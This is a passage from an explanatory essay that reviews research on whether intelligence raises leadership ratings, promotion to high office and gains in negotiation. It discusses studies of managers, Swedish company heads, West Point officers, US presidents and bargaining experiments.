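At a Wonderlic score of 35 (an IQ of about 128), the slope of the curve is −.61, according to the paper's table of slopes. Ratings there fall at a rate of .61 standard deviations for each further standard deviation of intelligence, which was about 12 IQ points among these managers. The paper's text gives both −.37 and −.61 as the slope at this score, but the table shows that −.37 is the slope at a score of 32.5 (an IQ of 124).

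Even the correct figures are probably too steep. The slope of a parabola changes at a constant rate, and the average slopes in the table are .55 at a score of 23, .33 at the sample's average of 25.3, and −.61 at 35. At the rate these slopes fall, ratings should peak at a score of 28.7 (an IQ of about 117), but the reported peak is at 30. Most likely, the researchers calculated the slopes, but not the peaks, after putting IQ and its square on separate standardized scales. If the peak and the slope at the average are both right, the slope at 35 should be about −.34, not the published −.61.

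The study's curve is a symmetric parabola that peaks at a score of 30, so a manager who scores 35 has the same predicted rating as one who scores 25. Since 25 is almost exactly the sample's average score, the curve predicts that managers with an IQ near 130 will be rated about the same as managers with average scores.

Few managers scored high enough to show directly whether ratings fall. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 38 of the 171 managers scored above the peak, about 10 scored above 35, and one or two scored above 40, which corresponds to an IQ of 140, so the study provides almost no evidence about exceptionally intelligent leaders.

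With so few high scorers, the apparent fall in ratings depends heavily on the choice to fit a parabola. A parabola cannot level off, so the best-fitting one will turn downward even if ratings rise and then stay flat. For example, if ratings rose steadily up to an IQ of 104 and then stayed level, the best-fitting parabola for scores distributed like these managers' would peak at an IQ of about 121. If ratings levelled off at the sample's average of 111, it would peak at about 126. A better test would fit a separate line to the managers above the supposed peak and check whether it slopes downward, but 38 managers are too few to give a precise answer.

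Differences in English fluency may explain why ratings level off early in this sample. All the managers took the test in English and under time pressure, but only 51 of the 379 worked in Britain, Ireland or the United States. A low score may partly reflect poor English, which would also make it harder to lead an international team. Once a manager spoke English well enough, a higher score might make little difference to the ratings. Controlling for country removes some of this effect, but people from the same country also differ in fluency.

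Antonakis and colleagues still found the curve when they removed a possible outlier, gave more weight to managers with more raters, or dropped the controls for company, country and year. When they predicted each manager's ratings from the data on all the others, the average error was 11% larger if they left intelligence out. That supports including intelligence, but not a peak in particular, because the comparison was with a model that had no intelligence term. They also ran this check only on styles that had already shown the curve.

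The curve appeared in eight of the ten leadership styles, but those results are not independent, because raters who find a manager inspiring also tend to find that manager considerate and good at strategy. The transformational styles correlated .63 with one another on average. When the researchers used all 379 managers, with a method that allows for missing test scores, the curve was significant in six of the ten styles.

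### Ratings, results and the missing mechanism

Every measure in the study is an opinion about the manager. In the 2004 meta-analysis of leadership, intelligence predicted a group's results better than it predicted ratings of the leader, so very intelligent managers could in principle receive lower ratings while their teams did better. Antonakis and colleagues make this point too. They quote the psychologist C. A. Gibb, who thought that the crowd "prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand", and they warn readers not to conclude that high intelligence is unimportant for leadership.

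Some reports of the study were less careful. Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, described it as evidence that too much intelligence can harm a leader's effectiveness, although the full headline attributes this judgment to peers and subordinates. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* does mention the earlier research on groups' objective results. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* reports that experts rate the more brilliant US presidents more highly, so people do not always think less of highly intelligent leaders.

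Subordinates' opinions of a leader are, however, a direct measure of one kind of influence, because a leader they find uninspiring has less power over them even if the organization performs well. If ratings do fall above an IQ of about 120, leaders above that point have less of this influence.

The study offers little evidence on why ratings might fall. Simonton's theory is that they fall because subordinates can't follow what the leader says, but the researchers didn't measure how well subordinates understood their managers or how intelligent the subordinates were. The theory also implies that subordinates should give lower ratings to managers who are much more intelligent than they are, while peers and bosses, who are more likely to be the manager's intellectual equals, should give lower ratings to managers who aren't intelligent enough. Averaging all the raters together hides any such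 difference.

Other explanations would fit equally well. Very intelligent managers might find the job boring, or spend more time on technical problems and less on people. Neither explanation involves being hard to understand, and a manager could correct either problem without becoming less intelligent.

### How selection can create a peak

Everyone in the study was already a middle manager, and their scores varied less than the general population's (a standard deviation of 6.2 Wonderlic points, compared with 7.3). Antonakis and colleagues reason that this made a curve harder to detect. Their reasoning holds if companies select people on intelligence alone, but companies usually select on several qualities at once, which can change the shape of a relation or even create a peak where none exists.

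Suppose that a company's middle managers have ability levels from 1 to 4 and social skill levels from 1 to 3, and that every combination is equally common. Each level of ability adds one point to a manager's rating, and each level of social skill adds three, so average ratings rise steadily with ability. The company then promotes everyone whose two levels add up to six or more to senior management, and a researcher studies the middle managers who remain.

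| Ability | Social skill of those who remain | Average rating before the promotions | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |

The researcher finds an inverted U, even though ability improves every manager's rating, because the company has already promoted the able managers who were good with people. The able managers who remain are not good with people. Departures could have the same effect if managers with both qualities leave to start firms or take better jobs.

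Selection into management biases the results in the opposite direction. If a company makes people of modest intelligence managers only when they are unusually good with others, its less intelligent managers will have higher ratings than people of their intelligence usually would. The benefit of intelligence will then look smaller than it is, or ratings may even dip in the middle. Both kinds of selection presumably affected the companies in the study, and the published data do not show which had the greater effect.

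None of the companies reported using intelligence tests to select people, but they could still have selected for ability through interviews and past work. Controlling for personality helps somewhat, because agreeableness strongly predicted ratings and the analysis compares managers with similar levels of it. But the personality scores were self-reported, and a warm, cooperative person can still be poor at running a meeting. To avoid the selection problem, researchers would have to test everyone who joined a company in the same years and keep collecting ratings of them, including those who rose to senior posts or left.

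### Whether intelligence stops helping elsewhere in life

In *Outliers*, Malcolm Gladwell popularized a broader version of the threshold idea, suggesting that IQ points above about 120 bring no measurable real-world advantage. Antonakis and colleagues reject this, although they also found that ratings of leaders peak near 120. They point out that a benefit can shrink at higher scores without disappearing, and that range restriction hides the relation between intelligence and success in studies limited to successful people.

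Much larger samples are available for this broader claim. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four studies that have followed people in the United States and Britain from youth into adulthood, the oldest of which began in 1957. The 48,558 participants took cognitive tests when young. The researchers compared these scores with later outcomes such as income, education, health, depression and sociability, and checked whether a curve fitted each relationship better than a straight line.

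Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or hardly changed. A straight line explained between 0.2% and 26% of the variation in an outcome, and a curve explained only another 0.1% on average. Nearly all the curves were too slight to matter or did not recur in another cohort or a later survey. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* reports no threshold beyond which higher scores stop helping and no sign that they do harm. A representative sample of this size should include about 1,100 people with IQs above 130, so a substantial downturn at the top would have been hard to miss.

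Smaller studies mostly agree. Clearer Thinking compared people of low, average and high IQ in its own data and found that IQ was related to most outcomes almost equally strongly in all three groups, except for a score for how good an employee someone was. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* describes an inverted U for debt, with people of average ability owing the most. This does not count against high ability, because owing less is usually an advantage. In the same research, the relationship between ability and financial stress was linear. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes a plateau in ability among top earners, which is a possible exception and more relevant to power.

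Czerwinski (2025) warns that psychological questionnaires may not measure the same thing in people of different intelligence, which can distort both straight-line and curved relations. Self-reported measures, such as those of depression and sociability, are vulnerable to this problem. Income and years of education are much less vulnerable, and they show no downturn.

The results of Brown and colleagues make a general ceiling at 120 very unlikely, but they do not directly contradict the finding about managers. None of the outcomes listed above is a subordinate's opinion of a boss. Degrees and salaries depend on exams, qualifications and the quality of someone's work, none of which requires average listeners to understand the person's reasoning. Very intelligent people can also choose occupations where their colleagues are nearly as intelligent, and Simonton's stratification model implies that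 they would lose little influence there. The manager study also compares people who hold similar posts, whereas studies of whole lives include the benefit of getting a better post. A higher IQ could win someone a promotion and then slightly lower their ratings in the new job.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the manager study, and Simonton, whose theory it tested, was one of its three authors. A convincing replication would need a much larger sample. About 6% of managers like these score above 35 on the Wonderlic, so finding 100 who do would mean testing roughly 1,700. It would also need to test the subordinates, because the theory concerns the gap in intelligence between leader and group. The most informative comparison would be between equally intelligent managers whose teams differ in ability. If Simonton is right, a manager with an IQ of 130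 should get lower ratings from a team that averages 100 than from one that averages 112.

A penalty that existed only in ratings could still affect who gains power, since companies often consult ratings when deciding whom to promote. Antonakis and colleagues expect the best IQ for a chief executive to be much higher than 120, because the job depends more on strategy than on daily relations, and they think there may be no peak for that job. In its summary of the study, the University of Lausanne asks whether poor ratings from subordinates and peers could hold back very intelligent managers who would do well in senior posts.

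## Who reaches high office

Promotion depends on colleagues' opinions, but also on qualifications, results, contacts and the number of vacancies. To see how much intelligence matters once all of these have had their effect, researchers compare large populations' test scores in youth with the posts they held as adults.

### Supervisors and managers in Britain

Some of the broadest evidence comes from two representative groups of British children followed into working life. Job records for the 17,000 who went on to work span four decades. On average, a child who scored one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability was 6.2 percentage points more likely to hold a leadership role as an adult. In one group, 37.3% of children with scores equivalent to an IQ of 115 later held leadership roles, compared with 25.4% of those at 85. In the other group, the figures were 27.8% and 15.1%. Children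 with higher scores also later supervised more employees.

These gaps correspond to modest correlations. If the tendency to lead is normally distributed and everyone above some cut-off gets a leadership role, the percentages imply that childhood ability correlates about .17 with this tendency in one group and .22 in the other. Both are close to the average correlation that Judge, Colbert and Ilies found when they pooled studies of leadership. Educational attainment explained part of the link between childhood ability and later leadership.

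Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Predicting Leadership Status Through Trait Emotional Intelligence and Cognitive Ability*. They tried to predict which of 6,247 employees in the United Kingdom were managers, using five ability scores, four self-reported emotional and social traits, age, gender, education and working hours. None of the ability scores was a statistically significant predictor, but sociability, a trait that combines assertiveness, emotion management and social awareness, was a strong one. Each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of being a manager by 2.73, enough to raise a 65% chance to about 83%. Holding an MBA roughly tripled the odds.

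An earlier study with the same ability test found that all five scores predicted a person's level of management after controlling for age and gender. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that emotional and social traits account for the effect of ability. Education could equally account for it. If intelligent people become managers partly because they get better degrees, comparing people with the same degrees removes that part of the effect. The five ability scores also overlap, so when they are entered together, the estimate for each reflects only the information that the other four lack.

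The result for sociability has a different weakness because many people were already managers when they described themselves, and years of running meetings may make someone feel more assertive. The childhood scores avoid this problem, so they are better evidence on whether ability helps people become managers. But they provide little evidence about high office, because most people who supervise others run small teams.

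### Company heads in Sweden

Swedish military records include men who rose to much higher positions. Military service was compulsory for men, and almost all of them took a two-day examination at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the results for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to records of who ran Swedish companies from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had headed a company with at least five employees.

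The cognitive test covered inductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each conscript and scored his "noncognitive ability", giving higher scores to men who were outgoing, independent, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. Eagerness to serve in the army did not raise the score. The table shows both average scores on the IQ scale, where 100 is the average for all the men.

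| Group | Number of men | Cognitive ability | Interview score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of companies with assets under SEK 100 million | 21,937 | 107 | 109 |
| SEK 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 111 | 114 |
| SEK 1 billion to 10 billion | 672 | 113 | 116 |
| Over SEK 10 billion (about $1.3 billion) | 148 | 116 | 120 |
| Doctors | 9,384 | 118 | 111 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 115 | 107 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 112 | 109 |
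| Finance professionals with degrees | 8,823 | 109 | 110 |

Heads of larger companies tended to be more able, but even those at the largest companies were slightly less intelligent on average than doctors, which supports Barak and Edelman's comparison. The heads of the largest companies stood out more for their interview scores than for their intelligence. They were also tall, averaging 183.5 cm compared with 179.1 cm for all the men.

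Adams and colleagues calculated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of heading a company of any size. Noncognitive ability, as assessed by interview, received 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Among men who already ran companies, a one standard deviation increase in cognitive ability was associated with about 13% more pay, compared with 11% for noncognitive ability. This was largely because abler men ran bigger companies.

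The median head of a large company scored higher than 83% of the men in cognitive ability. The remaining 17% were about 220,000 men, and almost none of them ran a large company in those seven years. On the three traits combined, the median head ranked above 95% of the men, but more than 60,000 had a better combination. Some of these men presumably didn't want to run a company, but about 18,000 were in corporate management, including 3,610 who headed smaller companies. Adams and colleagues therefore doubt that preferences explain why so few reached the top.

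These numbers are weaker evidence against the importance of ability than they seem, because there were only 148 men in the top posts and almost everyone had to miss out, whatever the companies were looking for. Men who scored above the median large-company head in cognitive ability were nearly five times as likely to hold such a post as men who scored below him (about one in 3,000 compared with one in 14,000).

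A rough calculation turns the average of 116 into a correlation. Suppose that suitability for running a large company, whatever it consists of, is normally distributed, and that the 148 most suitable men got the posts. They would average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. Their cognitive ability averaged 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation between the two would be

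1.04 / 3.9 ≈ .27

The same calculation gives .33 for the interview score and .17 for height. If companies had chosen solely by the highest cognitive test scores, the 148 men would have had an average IQ of nearly 160. Judge, Colbert and Ilies also found a correlation of .27, though mostly for far less powerful leaders. A correlation of this size should therefore produce an elite whose members are clever but seldom brilliant.

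Adams and colleagues conclude that the three traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability, because about one in twenty heads of large companies scored below the 47th percentile on the test.

### Whether ability levels off near the top

Adams and colleagues also used the Swedish data to test whether very high intelligence becomes a handicap for chief executives, as it may for middle managers rated by their subordinates. They split the top scorers in cognitive ability into four groups, each about 1% of the population. Pay kept rising roughly in a straight line with ability, except among the very lowest scorers. This fits what Antonakis and colleagues expected, that the best IQ for a chief executive is well above 120. However, pay isn't the same as followers' approval, and most of the men ran small companies.

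Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol reported in 2023 that ability levels off among top earners. This can be consistent with the results for company heads, because top earners come from many occupations. In the Swedish company data, men who headed firms with assets between SEK 100 million and 1 billion earned about twice as much as doctors but scored seven IQ points lower on average. Finance professionals also earned more than doctors and scored lower. Pooling such groups can flatten the relation between ability and pay even if more able people earn more within each occupation.

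The highest incomes also depend on much besides cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. The heads of the largest companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the professions in the table, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues accounted for these traits. The median head of a large company was in the top 0.1% for income but only in the top 5% for his combination of traits.

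The pattern is similar for politicians, who are chosen by voters and party members rather than company boards. Economists led by Ernesto Dal Bó reported in 2017 that Swedish politicians had scored above the population average on both the cognitive tests and the interview given to conscripts. The advantage remained when the researchers accounted for family background, so a privileged upbringing does not fully explain it.

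### Promotion in the United States Army

An army fills its senior posts from within, and the candidates start from similar positions. Researchers studied 5,505 graduates from 13 classes at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who stayed in the army long enough to be considered for early promotion to major. They compared three predictors of success: scores on the SAT (a college admission test, used here to measure cognitive ability), academic grades and military grades. The military grades were based on classes in military subjects and performance in eleven leader and follower positions over four years.

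Military grades predicted early promotion and selection to command a battalion considerably better than SAT scores or academic grades did. The differences between the predictors lasted more than 16 years.

Military grades have an advantage partly because they measure how well cadets performed in junior versions of the job that the army later assessed. Intelligent cadets may also have earned better military grades by learning faster, so the grades may include some of the effect of intelligence. Range restriction also weakens the SAT's predictions, because everyone in the analysis had got into West Point, graduated and remained in the army. The analysis shows that a record of leading is a better guide than a test score when choosing among able officers, but it does not measure the effect of intelligence across a whole population.

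### Presidents of the United States

The presidency is the most powerful post anyone has studied in this way. The presidents never all took the same intelligence test, and most died before such tests existed, so psychologists estimate their IQs from biographies.

In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated the IQs of 301 eminent people, eight of them US presidents. She compiled a chronology of each person's early achievements, and raters compared these with the ages at which ordinary children reach the same stage. IQ was mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100, so a child who did at 8 what most children do at 12 would have an IQ of 150. Cox also adjusted the estimates because some biographies were less informative than others. This adjustment raised the childhood IQs of both John Adams and James Madison from 120 to 150.

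Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, extended the estimates to all 42 men who had been president up to George W. Bush. For the 34 whom Cox had not covered, he predicted the missing scores statistically from two other measures, openness to experience and a score he calls Intellectual Brilliance. The openness scores came mainly from questionnaires filled in by experts on each president. For the Intellectual Brilliance scores, researchers removed identifying details from biographical descriptions of 39 presidents, and independent judges then decided which adjectives fitted each man.

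*Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* explains that the score is much broader than intelligence. It depends most on having wide interests and being artistic, inventive and curious, all of which count for more than the adjective "intelligent". Most of the presidents' IQs are therefore predictions from their apparent personalities. George W. Bush's estimates range from 111 to 139, depending on the version, and all depend on one very low rating for openness. The two authors who supplied that rating relied mainly on biographies of him and urged caution about it.

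Experts agree much more closely about how well the presidents performed. Simonton combined 12 sets of ratings and rankings by historians and other specialists into a score with a reliability of .99. This score correlates between .31 and .35 with the IQ estimates and .56 with Intellectual Brilliance. It rises linearly with brilliance, with no sign of a decline among the most brilliant presidents.

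Forty-one presidents are too few for a precise answer. Given sampling error alone, the observed correlation of .34 is compatible with a true one from about .04 to .59, and the guesswork in 34 of the IQs adds further uncertainty. Hindsight could also inflate the correlation. The judges didn't know whom they were rating, but the biographers did, and they may describe a successful president as wise and insightful partly because he succeeded. Simonton notes that experts' ratings of character and integrity do not closely follow their ratings of performance, which is evidence against a general bias of this kind, but biographers could still infer intellect from success.

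Circumstances account for most of the variation in the ratings. Simonton predicts 82% of the variation in one major survey from six factors: Intellectual Brilliance, years in office, years of war, assassination, having been a war hero, and scandal, which lowers the rating. Without Intellectual Brilliance, the other five still predict 77%. When the IQ estimates replace Intellectual Brilliance, they do not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount.

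Elections are closer to a test of persuasion, and brilliance seems less helpful there. It correlates −.36 with the winner's margin in the popular vote, and Simonton notes that highly intelligent presidents are much less likely to win by a landslide. The reason is unclear. Simonton's theory that people resist leaders they can't understand would explain the correlation. It might also be a selection effect, like the one that can create a false peak among managers, if parties nominate people who are either exceptionally brilliant or exceptionally popular. The figures leave out losing candidates, so they can't show whether a brighter candidate is more or less likely to win.

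### Why a post is an imperfect measure of influence

Intelligence could help people reach powerful posts even if it didn't make them more persuasive. The most obvious route is education, since intelligence helps people pass exams and employers often require degrees. Among the heads of Sweden's largest companies, 86% had a degree, compared with 26% of the men in the whole sample.

People can also reach high office by inheriting a position in a family firm, which gives them authority over employees from the first day, whether or not the employees find them convincing. Swedish company heads who had inherited their position had an average IQ of about 104, compared with 109 for the heads of firms outside family control. Adams and colleagues found that heirs still scored lower after accounting for company size.

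Hereditary monarchs need neither votes nor qualifications to take office. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* describes a study of 342 European monarchs in which ratings of intelligence correlated .67 with ratings of leadership, but only .13 with the number of notable events in the reign. The raters knew which monarch they were judging, so a good reputation could have raised both ratings. The correlation with events is less open to this bias, but war or a long life may explain an eventful reign better than the monarch's influence does.

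Many organizations also promote people because they are good at their current job. Sackett's group found a corrected correlation of .22 between ability and job performance. If performance correlated .50 with promotion, this would by itself produce a correlation of .11 between ability and promotion. The best engineer may become head of engineering for solving technical problems, before anyone knows whether other engineers will follow them.

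Even where persuasion matters, the candidate may have to persuade very few people. An army officer needs the approval of superiors, and a chief executive needs the approval of a board. Persuading a few experienced people who have known the candidate for years is different from moving a crowd or changing a stranger's mind. A national election is the main exception, but even there a candidate benefits from a party's loyal voters and from public dissatisfaction with the previous government.

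Much of an executive's power also comes with the post, such as the authority to close a factory. Adams and colleagues studied up to 1,683 executives who had moved between companies, looking for policies they took with them. The three traits, together with the year of the army test, explained no more than about 3% of the differences between executives in investment, acquisitions, borrowing, cash holdings, dividends or profitability. More intelligent executives borrowed somewhat more and made slightly more acquisitions. Their companies were slightly less profitable, perhaps because struggling companies look for more able executives.

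A person's post can also understate their influence. An adviser whose recommendations a president usually accepts may have more effect on policy than most cabinet members, and a campaigner may change millions of minds without holding any office. Neither would count as powerful in a study that measures power by job title. To isolate the effect of intelligence on persuasion, researchers need situations in which one person needs another's agreement and cannot use rank to get it.

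## How intelligence affects the results of negotiation

People in a negotiation usually can't order each other to agree, and the terms of the deal show how much each side gained. Researchers normally pair people at random and assign them invented roles, so good results don't come from rank or contacts. In several of these experiments, more intelligent people reached deals that were worth more to the two sides combined, but there is little evidence that they got more for themselves.

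### Dividing a fixed amount and enlarging it

Haggling over a single price is distributive bargaining. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $10 for an item and a buyer will pay no more than $35. Negotiation researchers call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both people better off than no sale, so the two are dividing $25. At $23, the seller gains $13 and the buyer $12. At $30, the seller gains $20 and the buyer $5, so the higher price shifts $7 from the buyer to the seller.

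Integrative bargaining needs at least two issues. Suppose an employer and a recruit still have to settle moving expenses and extra vacation. For the recruit, getting their way is worth 8 points on moving expenses and 2 on extra vacation. For the employer, these values are reversed.

| Deal | Recruit's points | Employer's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 |
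| The recruit wins on moving expenses and the employer on vacation | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| The recruit wins on both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The trade is better for both than the even split, even though the split looks fair. They will miss it if each assumes that the other cares most about the same issue, an error known as the fixed-pie bias. The recruit would do better still if the employer gave way on everything, getting 10 points instead of 8. The recruit has to understand what the employer wants in order to find the trade, but needs some kind of power over the employer to win both issues.

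Intelligence should help with both kinds of bargaining. *The Smart Negotiator* (Fulmer and Barry, 2004) links it to how negotiators acquire information, make decisions and choose tactics. Someone who learns quickly should work out the other side's interests sooner and avoid errors such as the fixed-pie bias. The advantage should be greatest in complex negotiations, where there is more to work out.

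### Haggling over a price

Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, tested each kind of bargaining separately. In their first experiment, 184 pairs of graduate management students bargained over the unit price of an industrial product, with the same limits of $10 and $35 as in the example above. A small part of each student's course grade depended on the result. Barry and Friedman measured cognitive ability by scores on the GMAT, a business school admission test of verbal and mathematical skills.

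Ability made almost no difference. Its correlation with gains was .09 for buyers and .02 for sellers, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. On average, a student who scored one standard deviation higher (about 60 GMAT points) gained about 30 cents more per unit, out of the $25 at stake. The experiment was large enough that the true correlation is unlikely to exceed about .16, so higher ability probably didn't give a big advantage.

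Range restriction probably lowers the observed correlation slightly. These students averaged about 600 on a test with a mean of about 500, and their scores varied less than those of all test-takers. If the standard deviation among all test-takers is about 100 points, the correction described earlier raises the average correlation from about .055 to only .09.

Other characteristics had clearer effects. Extraversion, which predicts leadership better than intelligence does, was a handicap here and had a correlation of −.26 with buyers' gains. The average price was $18.01 when an outgoing seller met a reserved buyer and $23.07 when a reserved seller met an outgoing buyer. There were only 34 such pairs, but the $5 difference is a fifth of the amount at stake. Outgoing students were more prone to anchoring, or letting the other side's first offer pull their counteroffer toward it. Intelligence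 was not related to anchoring.

A student's target price correlated more strongly with gains than any trait did, at .57 among buyers and .60 among sellers. But Barry and Friedman asked about these targets only after the negotiation, when the result might have affected students' memories. More intelligent students did not set more ambitious targets, and more intelligent sellers opened with slightly more modest demands.

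Barry and Friedman had expected cognitive ability to help, and they suggest that it didn't because the exercise required too little reasoning. The instructions gave both students their limits and explained what would happen if they failed to agree. The result therefore applies best to bargaining that depends mainly on nerve and tactics, such as buying a used car.

### Designing a contract

The task in the second experiment required more thought. In each of 49 pairs, one student represented the developer of a shopping mall and the other a large store that might move in. Each pair had to write a contract clause on how freely the store could change the use of its space or sublet it. They were given no list of options, so they had to invent terms and judge for themselves how much each was worth.

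Forty-three pairs reached an agreement. Two doctoral students who didn't know the study's purpose scored each agreement for its value to the developer, its value to the store, and how fully it served the interests of both. Barry and Friedman had GMAT scores for both members of only 38 of these pairs.

In those pairs, the two students' summed ability correlated .40 with joint value (the value to the developer plus the value to the store) and .50 with how well the deal served both sides. Extraversion and agreeableness made no difference to either measure. When both students scored at or above the median for ability, which happened in only eight pairs, joint value averaged 8.9 points, compared with 8.0 when only one did and 7.5 when neither did.

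These correlations look much larger than those for leadership or job performance, but they describe pairs rather than individuals. If two randomly paired people contribute equally to a result, the correlation for their summed ability is √2 times the correlation for each person's ability. Correlations of .40 and .50 for pairs therefore correspond to about .28 and .35 per person. The first is close to the .27 that Judge, Colbert and Ilies found for leadership, though their figure is corrected for range restriction and the .28 is not.

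The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 38 pairs. The true correlation could be anywhere from about .09 to .64 for the .40 estimate, and from about .21 to .71 for the .50 estimate. The scoring adds some uncertainty too. The two raters had to spread the agreements over a seven-point scale in a fixed pattern, with most near the middle, so a score shows only how an agreement compares with the other 42. Even so, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because both ranges are above zero.

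The more surprising finding is who benefited. The table gives the correlation between each negotiator's ability and the value of the deal. The figures for joint value follow from the two rows above them.

| Value of the deal | Developer's ability | Store representative's ability | Summed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the developer | −.26 | .14 | −.08 |
| To the store | .50 | .07 | .39 |
| To both together | .32 | .27 | .40 |

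Each negotiator's intelligence raised the joint value by a similar amount, but neither negotiator clearly gained from being more intelligent. The store did much better when it faced an intelligent developer. Intelligent developers did slightly worse than others, though chance could explain that difference. Barry and Friedman think an intelligent negotiator can see what the other side needs and provide it while giving up little, but does not get more in return.

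This pattern may be specific to the exercise. Barry and Friedman thought that one side had more to gain from creative solutions than the other, and a different contract might have spread the benefits more evenly. A single negotiation between two students is also a noisy measure of either one's ability.

### Whether intelligent negotiators keep what they create

A negotiation's result depends on both people, so someone who does well once may have had a weak opponent. In 2008, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and four colleagues addressed this problem with a round-robin study, in which each person negotiates with several others in turn. Averaging over several partners reduces the influence of any one of them, and the repeated negotiations show whether the same people keep doing well. According to the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual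 Differences Matter?*, the participants were nearly 150 MBA students, and the researchers scored how much value each student created and claimed.

The program's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* reports that more intelligent students created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it for themselves, so intelligence had no significant effect on their overall performance. The two effects can easily cancel out. For example, if an intelligent negotiator raises the total from 100 points to 110 but takes 45% of it instead of 50%, their own gain falls from 50 points to 49.5, while the other side's rises from 50 to 60.5. Students who scored high on creativity similarly found unusual trades but did not get better results overall.

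Students performed at a similar level from one negotiation to the next, so some were better negotiators than others. Intelligence did not distinguish the better negotiators from the worse ones, and gender, ethnic background and physical attractiveness did not explain much of the difference either. Students who cared most about their own results did better, as did those who believed that people can learn to negotiate.

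This study provides stronger evidence than Barry and Friedman's second experiment that intelligent negotiators do not keep the value they create, because it covers more people and does not rely on one meeting or one side of a contract. But both studies used management students, who are probably all intelligent enough to follow an ordinary negotiation. Neither sample would show whether people who struggle to understand an offer do considerably worse, as they might.

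### A negotiation for money

Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, paid people according to their results, because students in a classroom exercise may care less about points than about being liked. They recruited 130 young adults, most of them undergraduates at a Swiss university, and formed 65 pairs of the same sex and similar age. One person in each pair played a recruiter and the other an employee. Everyone received 60 Swiss francs for taking part, plus 9 to 32 francs depending on the points they earned in the negotiation.

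The pairs had 30 minutes to agree on eight terms of a job contract, with five options for each. The two sides had opposite interests on two terms and wanted the same thing on two others. The remaining four mattered more to one side than to the other, so the pair could gain by trading concessions on them, such as moving expenses for vacation. Neither negotiator could see the other's points. The best possible deal was worth 13,200 points to the pair, but the average was 9,450, so a clever negotiator had plenty of room to do better.

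Schlegel and colleagues found that scores on a 20-minute reasoning test predicted neither a pair's total (r = −.01) nor a person's own gains (r = .02). They excluded one pair that failed to agree.

The study conflicts with Barry and Friedman's less than it seems to. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect weak effects reliably. They found a correlation near zero between summed ability and the total in 64 pairs, which is compatible with a true correlation as high as about .23. Barry and Friedman's result is compatible with a true correlation as low as .09. The true correlation for pairs could be between .09 and .23, in which case each person's ability would correlate with the total at only about .1.

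The tasks and tests also differed. Barry and Friedman's students wrote their own terms, while the Swiss participants chose from set options, which gave them less room to invent a solution. Schlegel and colleagues point out that the GMAT tests skills their reasoning test did not, such as interpreting graphs and tables. In the round-robin study, students negotiated several times, so the intelligent ones had a chance to learn from experience. Any of these differences could explain why ability seemed to matter in one study and not in another, but no one has varied them one at a time.

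### Reading the other side's emotions

Schlegel and colleagues also tested emotion recognition ability. Participants watched 83 short clips in which actors expressed 14 emotions through face, voice and posture, and chose the word that best described the emotion in each clip. A negotiator who notices slight relief or irritation at an offer might work out which terms the other person cares about, even if that person is trying to hide this.

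Recruiters who did well on this test reached deals with a higher total (standardized coefficient of .31), but the extra points went mainly to the employees. A recruiter's score had a coefficient of .42 for the employee's gains and −.03 for the recruiter's own. Intelligent developers in the mall exercise similarly created value that went to the other side. Schlegel and colleagues take the recruiter result as a sign that people who read emotions well also care more about the other person and are willing to give up more of the extra value.

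The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the coefficients. Employees' skill at recognizing emotions had no effect on the pair's total, and Schlegel and colleagues had not predicted that only recruiters' skill would matter. They suggested afterwards that recruiters have more control over the discussion. Across everyone in the study, emotion recognition correlated only .12 with the pair's total and .10 with a person's own gains. When the researchers added a test of emotional understanding (knowing which situations produce which emotions), the coefficient for recruiters' emotion recognition fell from .31 to .08. They ran many such analyses, so a few would probably have reached significance by chance.

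An earlier experiment with business students, which Schlegel and colleagues cite, also linked emotion recognition to higher totals. In that experiment, it was also weakly related to larger gains for the negotiator. The students took part in a management class, where a reputation as a poor negotiator could have consequences, so they may have used the skill more selfishly.

### Reviews of the research

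In a meta-analysis by Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, cognitive ability predicted negotiation results, as did emotional intelligence and all of the Big Five personality traits except conscientiousness. The results they examined included a negotiator's own economic gains, the joint gains, and how satisfied each side felt. The findings contradict the belief, held by most researchers for decades, that personal characteristics hardly affect negotiations. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein trace this belief to an early review of limited data.

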